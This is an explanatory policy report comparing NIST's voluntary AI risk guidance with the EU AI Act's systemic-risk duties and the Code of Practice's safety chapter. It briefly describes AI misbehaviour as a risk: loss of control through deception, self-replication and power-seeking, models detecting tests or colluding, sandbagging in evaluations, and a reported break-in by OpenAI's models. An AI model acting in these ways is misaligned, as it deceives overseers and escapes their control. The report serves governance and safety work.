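# Voluntary NIST AI risk governance and the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice

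## NIST's AI risk guidance and the EU Code of Practice

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in January 2023 for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to comply with the AI Act, a binding EU law with extra duties for the makers of the most capable models.

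NIST's guidance and the EU Code of Practice overlap considerably. A company that follows either one works out what could go wrong with its AI, tests for it, tries to reduce the danger and keeps records. A US developer that has built its risk management on NIST's guidance may therefore have done most of the European work already, depending partly on whether the comparison is with the EU AI Act or the Code. The Act's provisions on the riskiest general-purpose models are short and general, while the Code is long and detailed, and signing it is voluntary. The difference matters most for five duties: deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, allocating responsibility for that risk inside the company, getting independent outsiders to evaluate the model, reporting serious incidents, and writing a report on each model for the regulator.

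### How the AI RMF works

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works mainly on measurement. It runs laboratories, sells reference materials that industry uses to check its instruments, and helps write technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies. Congress asked it for an AI risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST consulted on it through a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. NIST presents the resulting *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) as voluntary and suitable for any sector and any use of AI.

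The core of the document is a hierarchy with four functions at the top:

- **Govern** covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, roles, training and culture.
- **Map** is the work of establishing what a particular AI system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** covers testing the system and tracking its risks over time.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat, treating them, and responding when something goes wrong.

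The Govern function applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management. An organisation can apply the Map, Measure and Manage functions to individual systems, at the relevant stages of each system's life.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, 72 in all. A subcategory is a numbered outcome that an organisation should be able to show it has reached. MAP 1.5, one of the shortest, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is NIST's term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. A company carries out MAP 1.5 by deciding its tolerance and writing it down, with no prescribed level, method or deadline. This is fairly typical, as most subcategories are broad enough to fit both a bank that screens loan applications and a laboratory that trains frontier models. Two organisations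 can therefore carry out all 72 and still behave very differently.

NIST also publishes a Playbook, a companion resource that suggests actions for the subcategories. Following it is voluntary too. NIST does not certify anyone against the AI RMF, no regulator inspects for it, and a company that skips a subcategory faces no penalty under it. NIST expects organisations to apply the guidance "in varying degrees and capacities". A company's statement that it follows the AI RMF is its own assessment, and could refer to anything from a full programme with records for every subcategory to a policy document that uses the same four headings.

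The guidance also covers a very broad range of harms. NIST says a trustworthy AI system works reliably and safely, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. People should also be able to understand how it reaches its outputs, and someone should be accountable for them. This list covers both catastrophic misuse of a frontier model and a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants. A company has to decide for itself how much effort to put into each.

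### The Generative AI Profile

A NIST profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology or setting. The most important one for developers of large models is the Generative AI Profile, also known as NIST AI 600-1. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. According to Werner (2024), in *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final version on 26 July 2024, both with the same 12 categories of risk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the Profile.

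The 12 categories include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, confabulation (a model confidently producing falsehoods), data privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement and the environmental impact of computing. NIST suggests a little over 200 actions to address these risks. Each action has a code that links it to one AI RMF subcategory. For example, GV-1.1-001 is the first action under GOVERN 1.1. Some subcategories have many actions and some have none. Not every action applies to every reader, because a company that trains a model and a company that buys access to one control different things.

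The Profile is more useful to the developer of a large model than the AI RMF alone, because its suggested actions are usually concrete enough for a team to carry out. It is still voluntary, though, and the developer chooses which actions are relevant. NIST has drafted narrower guidance on the misuse of the most capable models (NIST AI 800-1), and researchers at Berkeley have written their own profile of the AI RMF for developers of such models.

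### Where NIST's guidance stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, though NIST has been revising it for some time. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The online text now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In a slide presentation of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised AI RMF as upcoming work. NIST's AI news list in early December 2026 included neither a revised version nor a draft of one.

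If NIST makes only the changes in the Action Plan, the revision would probably not change much for a company with European customers. The material on fairness is the most likely to change. The plan's instruction doesn't mention roles inside a company, outside evaluation or incidents, so the subcategories on those subjects could well keep their current wording. NIST is free to go further than the instruction and has had plenty of time to do so.

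NIST's guidance has changed less than the organisation around it. Under Biden, NIST gained a US AI Safety Institute, with which leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans on 3 June 2025 to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A US developer should therefore not expect CAISI to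 help it prepare for dealing with EU regulators.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

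The long name in the title of that mission statement is the centre's new official name, which comes from a change of vocabulary across the US government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new terms refer to the same technology. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order relies on the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts and other historical documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition to Congress, including whether it should replace the statutory one.

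NIST adopted the new terms quickly. On 2 November it announced *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting held in May, before the order existed. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against "SI systems", and on 24 November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about the extra ability people gain from using a model. In NIST papers from the autumn of 2026, "SI" means the same as "AI" and does not imply a new class of machine. The AI RMF has kept its old name so far, even in the menu of NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which had its new title by the day after the signing.

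### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Among other things, it regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Every company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider") has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of general-purpose models *with systemic risk* have further duties on safety and security.

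"Systemic risk" has a specific legal meaning in the EU AI Act, whereas NIST uses "systemic" in its everyday sense when it notes that AI risks can be "systemic or localized". Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. A biased recruitment tool can therefore do serious harm without posing a systemic risk under the Act.

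Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total is a rough proxy for the model's likely capability. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the systemic risk category. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

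The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter were uneasy about the 10^25 threshold. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk duties. But training runs keep growing, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Their complaint seems fair, since the definition is about the most advanced models and the threshold is fixed. For now, though, the threshold is still the first thing that matters for a company.

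Article 55(1) of the Act contains the four duties that follow. In close paraphrase, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may come from the development, the placing on the market or the use of the model;
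- (c) keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models and enforces these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025.

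CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how a provider should carry out these duties. Duty (b) sets no scale of risk and does not define when a provider has mitigated risk enough. Article 55(1) does not mention an outside evaluator, who inside the company should answer for the risk, or a report that the provider must submit before release; the Code includes these elements.

### The Code of Practice

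The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to chair the drafting. Over nine months they went through several drafts, with comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk, and from here on "the Code" means that chapter.

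Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, but providers may demonstrate it in other ways. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

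Signatories make ten promises, or Commitments, each of which breaks down into numbered Measures:

| Commitment | Subject | What the signatory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Writes, applies and updates a company-wide document on systemic risk |
| 2 | Systemic risk identification | Works out which systemic risks the model could pose |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Studies each risk, with model evaluations among other methods |
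| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Makes the model's behaviour and use safer |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protects the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Reports to the AI Office on each model |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assigns responsibility and resources inside the company |
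| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Tracks, documents and reports serious incidents |
| 10 | Additional documentation and transparency | Keeps records and, where necessary, publishes summaries |

In its Safety and Security Framework, a signatory describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models and who is responsible for that work. It also sets out the systemic risk tiers it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers are measurable levels, defined at least by model capabilities. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and keep it up to date afterwards.

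Commitments 2 to 6 work as a loop. Before a model goes on the EU market, the signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safety or security mitigations and starts again from identification. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. Removing the AI RMF's references to misinformation would presumably make it less helpful with manipulation. Between full rounds, the signatory runs lighter evaluations at trigger points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount or user access widens.

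A company that has used the AI RMF would recognise most of these steps, since identification resembles Map, analysis resembles Measure, and mitigation resembles Manage. But NIST wrote the AI RMF for AI systems, while the drafters of the Code wrote it for models, and the surrounding system is relevant only so far as it affects what the model can do. Signatories to the Code also accept that adequate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so their obligations grow as the field advances, whereas the wording of the AI RMF has not changed since January 2023.

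Under one recital of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute edition, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. The AI RMF, however, is guidance from one country's agency and not an international standard, although NIST has said it intends to align the framework with such standards.

### The example developer

A hypothetical US company offers a general-purpose model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Some customers are in the EU. The company used 3×10^25 operations to train the model, three times the threshold.

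The Act covers the company even though it is American, because the rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Offering access through an API counts as placing the model on the market. The model is above the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. If it has no good argument for being an exception, all four duties in Article 55(1) apply to it.

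The hypothetical company carries out all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF and every action in the Generative AI Profile that is relevant to a developer of its kind, and it documents that it has done so. Probably few real companies do as much. The assumption is deliberately generous. If the company had followed only half of NIST's guidance, it might fall short of the EU Code through its own negligence, which would reveal little about the guidance.

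The example developer also does nothing beyond the guidance. Many subcategories leave the company a choice, and one of the options would often suit the AI Office. The developer gets no credit for an option just because the guidance allowed it. Under MAP 1.5, for example, it has a written risk tolerance. This could be a set of capability levels, each with a justification, which would look a lot like the Code's systemic risk tiers, or it could be a paragraph about financial loss and reputation. Both satisfy NIST's wording.

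Finally, the company has not signed the Code, which puts it in roughly Meta's position. The ten Commitments do not bind it, and it has to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 in some other way. But it can hardly ignore the Code, because, as CSET noted when the text came out, the Code is a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from a provider that takes its own route.

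## What a developer must show the EU AI Office

The example developer has to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act but not with the Code, so a gap between NIST's guidance and the Code is not automatically a breach of the law. The developer can omit a measure that signatories take, provided it persuades the Commission that its own approach is good enough.

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act sets out four duties on systemic risk, and Article 55(2) covers how a provider proves that it has carried them out. The provider can rely on a code of practice, comply with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

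### Three ways to prove compliance

Most of the large Western developers rely on the Code. A signatory follows its Commitments and Measures, and the Commission focuses on checking that it does. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) called this a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". A company that signs only one chapter must prove its compliance on the other subjects another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on the Code, a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign any updated version.

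A harmonised standard would give a provider more protection than the Code does. This is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support EU law. A provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the duties the standard covers. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers the same presumption, but the Commission's guidelines reserve it for harmonised standards. In principle, the Commission could therefore find a signatory in breach of Article 55 even if the signatory had followed every Measure in the Code. That seems unlikely while the Commission and the AI Board regard the Code as adequate.

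No harmonised standard for Article 55 seems to exist yet. In 2025, the Commission described the Code as a temporary tool until standards were ready, and the think tank interface pointed out that European standards bodies can take years to develop them. As recently as 2 December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described providers' choice as signing the Code or complying with its three chapters another way. The Commission can adopt its own common specifications if the standards bodies take too long or their work is unsatisfactory.

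The example developer has not signed the Code and has no standard to follow, so it needs alternative adequate means of compliance. The Act does not define "adequate", but it puts the burden of proof on the provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the provider must argue that its means are adequate. Article 55(2) does not prevent a company from presenting a risk programme built on the AI RMF, but the Commission would assess what the company has done under it.

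### What the Commission expects from non-signatories

A provider outside the Code must report to the AI Office the measures it has implemented and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, all providers must submit documents to the AI Office, including this report, through the EU SEND platform.

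For the explanation, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they are complying. The AI Office will typically want more detail, including on any changes they make to a model after release.

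The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The gap analysis is just an example of how a provider might make its case, but it is probably the most persuasive document to send to an office that has already endorsed the Code and knows it well. A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore need not do what signatories do, but it will probably have to explain why it does things differently.

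Such an analysis could involve a lot of work in cybersecurity, for example. Article 55(1)(d) requires an "adequate level" of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. In the Future of Life Institute edition of the Code, signatories define which attackers they intend to withstand. These must at least include outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories then keep a register of every device that stores the parameters of an unreleased model, encrypt those parameters with at least 256-bit security, and take a few dozen further precautions. They may substitute other precautions that achieve the same objectives.

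The example developer has carried out MEASURE 2.7, the AI RMF subcategory on evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. It may be very well protected, but its records need not name a particular attacker. To complete the gap analysis, it would have to work out whether its defences would stop a group like the one the Code describes. If so, it has a good argument that its protection is adequate, whichever framework it used. If not, citing MEASURE 2.7 is unlikely to persuade anyone.

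A developer that took its list of risks from the Generative AI Profile might never have tested for loss of control over the model. This is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, but none of the Profile's 12 categories is about it. Article 55(1)(b) does not name loss of control either, but it requires developers to assess "possible systemic risks", and the Commission has endorsed a Code under which every signatory treats loss of control as one. The developer would therefore have a weak argument that it has no duty to look for this risk, and would do better to run the tests.

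For each item in the Code, the developer needs to know whether Article 55 also requires it. If it does, the developer must do it and can't substitute an alternative. If the item appears only in the Code, the developer can use another method that achieves the purpose of Article 55. One recital of the Code supports judging methods by their results, since it welcomes more efficient alternatives that lead to equal or better safety or security. A non-signatory that could show equal results would have a strong case. The Act's wording leaves room for the Commission to accept slightly worse results as "adequate", but it is unclear whether the Commission would do so.

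### Who has signed and who has refused

The list of signatories has become shorter, though it isn't clear why. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave the total at the start of August 2025, and by September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies for the whole Code. The best-known developers on the original list are still there. IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and ServiceNow have also signed, along with many much smaller firms. Most of the signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. A company without one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will apply to.

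xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objected to the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. It must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative means. The safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three for a frontier developer, so it's notable that xAI accepted this one.

TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company had signed by August 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, and so was Meta.

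Meta refused to sign any of the Code. According to Newswav, it complained that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The second complaint is as much about EU policy as about the Code, and refusing to sign does not change that policy. EU sources replied that companies were free to decide whether to sign, but that those which did not would have to show in other ways that they were meeting their obligations under the Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that non-signatories would also lack the legal certainty that signatories get.

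Meta's choice may still be reasonable for a company that dislikes the Code's details. Article 55 is much shorter than the Code, and a non-signatory can design and defend its own methods. But it faces closer questioning, and the Commission may reject those methods after the company has built its compliance programme around them. The example developer is in the same position, though it probably has fewer lawyers.

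Non-signatories also have less contact with the regulator. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, so that they apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how studying the use of a released model can help a provider assess systemic risk. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), it also told members that they should rarely use clauses that let a company proceed because a competitor has released something unsafe. A company outside the Taskforce can read summaries of such meetings, but it can't ask questions or try to persuade the AI Office.

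### Does following NIST's guidance already count?

The best argument that NIST alignment is enough begins with GOVERN 1.1, the first subcategory in the AI RMF, under which an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal and regulatory requirements that involve AI. Article 55 is one of those requirements for any company that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, so a company that has carried out all 72 subcategories must have dealt with it. If the AI Office finds a company in breach of Article 55, that company can't have fully followed the AI RMF.

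This argument has some merit, but it doesn't help the company much. GOVERN 1.1 contains nothing about systemic risk, and its wording would stay the same if the EU repealed Article 55 or made it stricter, so the company has to get all the substance from the Act. The argument is also circular as evidence. To find out whether the company had managed its legal duties properly, the AI Office would first have to check whether it complied with Article 55, and after that it would have no use for GOVERN 1.1.

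The argument also relies on a demanding reading of "managing". A company could plausibly claim to manage a legal requirement by entering it in a register, assigning a lawyer to it and setting a date for review. The example developer deserves credit for recognizing and recording that Article 55 applies to it. It gets no credit for the evaluations, mitigations and reports themselves, because it could have a complete legal register without having done any of them.

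A second argument starts from recital (d) of the Code, on international standards. If NIST's guidance qualified as such a standard, a company could cite the AI RMF in place of many of the Measures. The example developer is not a signatory, so the recital doesn't apply to it directly. But it could reasonably argue that the AI Office should also accept from a non-signatory any evidence it accepts from a signatory.

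NIST's guidance is national, whereas international standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies from around the world. The Code seems to make the same distinction. Signatories report how far their security aligns with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance", and the Code's example of such guidance is a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. NIST's publications would also count as other guidance. A signatory could usefully mention them in its report, but they would not replace a Measure.

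If ISO adopted the AI RMF word for word, signatories could then rely on it, but only to the extent that it covered a given provision of the Code. MEASURE 2.7 would still not specify an attacker, and MAP 1.5 would still allow any kind of risk tolerance. The AI RMF would match the Code better where the Code's own text is general, as in its provisions on risk culture. For those provisions, a signatory could probably make good use of the AI RMF's several subcategories on training, communication and a safety-first attitude.

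The most helpful official text for a NIST-aligned developer is in the Commission's guidelines. When the AI Office assesses compliance, including on cybersecurity, accountability and governance processes, it may consider whether the provider has implemented "relevant technical standards". The Commission mentions harmonised standards in particular but does not exclude others. Read generously, the term could include NIST's guidance. That guidance would then be one consideration among several, and the AI Office could give it little weight.

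Neither NIST nor the Commission appears to have declared the AI RMF equivalent to Article 55 or the Code. The Safety and Security chapter does not mention NIST, and the Commission's advice to non-signatories does not name the AI RMF or any other national framework as an adequate alternative. Such a declaration would also be difficult to write, because one company can follow the AI RMF far more thoroughly than another.

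### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in Article 55 on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand information from a provider, evaluate the provider's model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market.

It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The legal analysis *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that fines are for intentional or negligent infringements, and that a provider also risks one by failing to comply with a request for information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reported that refusing such a request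 is enough for a fine. A non-signatory therefore risks a fine if it ignores a request, even if it expects to show that its alternative means of compliance are adequate.

Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission may treat commitments a provider has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets the amount. The guidelines contain no similar provision for companies that have followed another framework. The example developer could still cite its NIST work as evidence that it had tried to comply, which might help to show that a breach was not negligent. That evidence would be less persuasive if the developer's own gap analysis had identified the problem months earlier.

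Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension matters less as companies replace those models. If the example developer released its model in 2026, it has no extra time.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, wrote that they were not as simple as the title suggested. From the requests, Mätzler concluded that the AI Office expected providers to have done the following by then:

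- checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk;
- drafted the necessary documentation;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the Code, or complied with its three chapters another way.

Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 obligations. Mätzler's wording on the Code is notable because the Act requires non-signatories to comply with its articles, not the Code's chapters. The wording may just be a convenient summary. But if the AI Office takes a similar view, it will go through the Code's subjects one by one even with a company that never signed, and the example developer would need an answer on each.

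Besides making requests, the AI Office can get information through three channels it has launched: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for a whistleblower channel in July 2025. Under the Act, companies that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider, so the example developer's API customers could prompt an investigation. Article 53 of the Act also requires every provider to cooperate with the Commission as necessary, whether or not it has signed the Code.

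The AI Office's main limitation is probably its size. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit in charge of using the new powers had 36 staff in late July 2026, a few days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, which seems to be the same team, and 200 for all work on the AI Act. They also thought the Commission should pay more and recruit faster, as the British government had done for its AI Security Institute.

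A team of 36 cannot study every frontier model in depth. The Commission has said that it will mostly check whether signatories keep to the Code, which takes fairly little staff time. The office could well spend much of its remaining time on non-signatories whose methods it doesn't yet understand.

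## Deciding whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable

A provider could always make its model a little safer by testing it for longer or blocking more uses, so at some point it has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk. Signatories choose their own limits, justify them in writing, measure each model against them, and hold back a model that fails. NIST also leaves the limits to the company, so how much its framework differs from the Code depends on the rest of the procedure.

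### The risks a signatory has to consider

Four systemic risks are compulsory under Commitment 2, and the Future of Life Institute edition of the Code has a short definition of each:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from a model that enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or obtain such weapons.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intentions, self-replication, deception and power-seeking.
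- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might find software vulnerabilities automatically, write the code to exploit them, or help attackers reach more targets.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

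A signatory can't leave out one of these risks just because its model seems harmless in that respect. It may be able to do less work on that risk, since the recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from the broad kinds of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk and must draw on examples that include major accidents, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and keeps those that meet the Act's definition. Sources can include a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, a tendency to collude with other AI models, and a very large number of users. For each remaining risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

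Under Commitment 3, the signatory analyzes the risk by gathering outside information, evaluating the model, tracing how it could cause harm, and estimating how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be rough. In principle, a label such as "moderate" is enough, and so is a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

### Tiers and forecasts

The limits must be more exact than the risk estimates. For each identified risk, a signatory defines systemic risk tiers in its framework. These tiers are measurable levels of capability, and the signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory can use other criteria, except for the four compulsory risks.

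Signatories must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a signatory could set every tier below its current model's level, and no tier would trigger a response as later versions improved. If a model reaches the top tier, the signatory must therefore define a higher one.

A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The signatory describes how it will use its tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justifies why that method ensures that they are. It also outlines the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier. In practice, a tier can trigger stronger safeguards. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template framework that takes this approach in November 2025. A company that uses the template compares its results with its tiers, then checks whether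 its mitigations are effective enough for the level of risk it has measured.

The Code does not define "acceptable" on its own. Its glossary defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" only as the criteria a signatory uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable, so a company can't look up what counts as acceptable.

For each risk with tiers, a signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It could give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 30% chance by next June and 70% by the end of the following year. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may use surveys and general forecasts, or work on the estimate with other providers. METR (2025) gave these estimates their own section in an August version of the template, and the Signatory Taskforce discussed them in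 March 2026.

The forecasts are useful mainly because safeguards take time to build. If a company expects to pass a cyber tier in nine months but needs a year to finish its next set of security measures, it still has time to do something about the gap. The AI Office also learns roughly when to expect more dangerous models. It can't hold companies too strictly to the dates, though, because under one recital any information about future developments is subject to change. A company might also have commercial reasons to keep its forecasts vague, and a wide enough range would be hard to prove wrong.

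### The safety margin

When a signatory compares a model with its criteria, it has to include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty.

One uncertainty is about the sources of the risk, for instance because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. Another is about the mitigations, which users might get around or switch off. The third is about the assessment itself, and the Code's main example is under-elicitation, where testers fail to get the best performance out of a model and its score is lower than it should be. They may have written poor prompts, given it too little computing time, or not connected it to the right tools. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

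Signatories are supposed to reduce under-elicitation before they allow for it in the safety margin. Their evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario would be. The evaluators must also match the way customers will probably use the model, including the software and tools around it. Some doubt remains even then, because attackers may spend far longer with a released model than its evaluators did. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as something to take into account when setting the margin, but it gives no figure and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk.

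### Proceeding or stopping

The signatory then applies its criteria, with the margin, to each risk and to the overall risk. A model could therefore fail even if every individual risk is just within its limit, although the Code doesn't prescribe a way of adding the risks together.

If the risks are acceptable, the signatory may proceed. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable and keep them so. As necessary, it withholds the model, restricts access to it, or withdraws it from the market. It then adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. The rule covers a model's development and use as well as its release, so a signatory can't necessarily keep using a model with unacceptable risks internally while it works on safeguards. Other Commitments cover who makes the decision and how the signatory explains it to the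 AI Office.

This rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. The AI Office has nevertheless left some room for "marginal-risk" clauses that create one, provided that companies use them rarely and, as the CADE Project reported, with appropriate safeguards. The reasoning is presumably that if a dangerous capability is already on the market, one more model with that capability adds little danger. A signatory could try to include this argument in its acceptance criteria. Allowing it is risky, because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others.

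### NIST's counterparts

NIST and the Code both treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The decision process in the AI RMF also has a similar outline, with five subcategories that matter most:

| Subcategory | What the company does |
|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Determines and documents its risk tolerance |
| MAP 5.1 | Identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact |
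| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluates safety regularly, and demonstrates that the remaining risk is within its tolerance |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Determines whether development or deployment should proceed |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Documents the residual risk, meaning the risk it has not mitigated |

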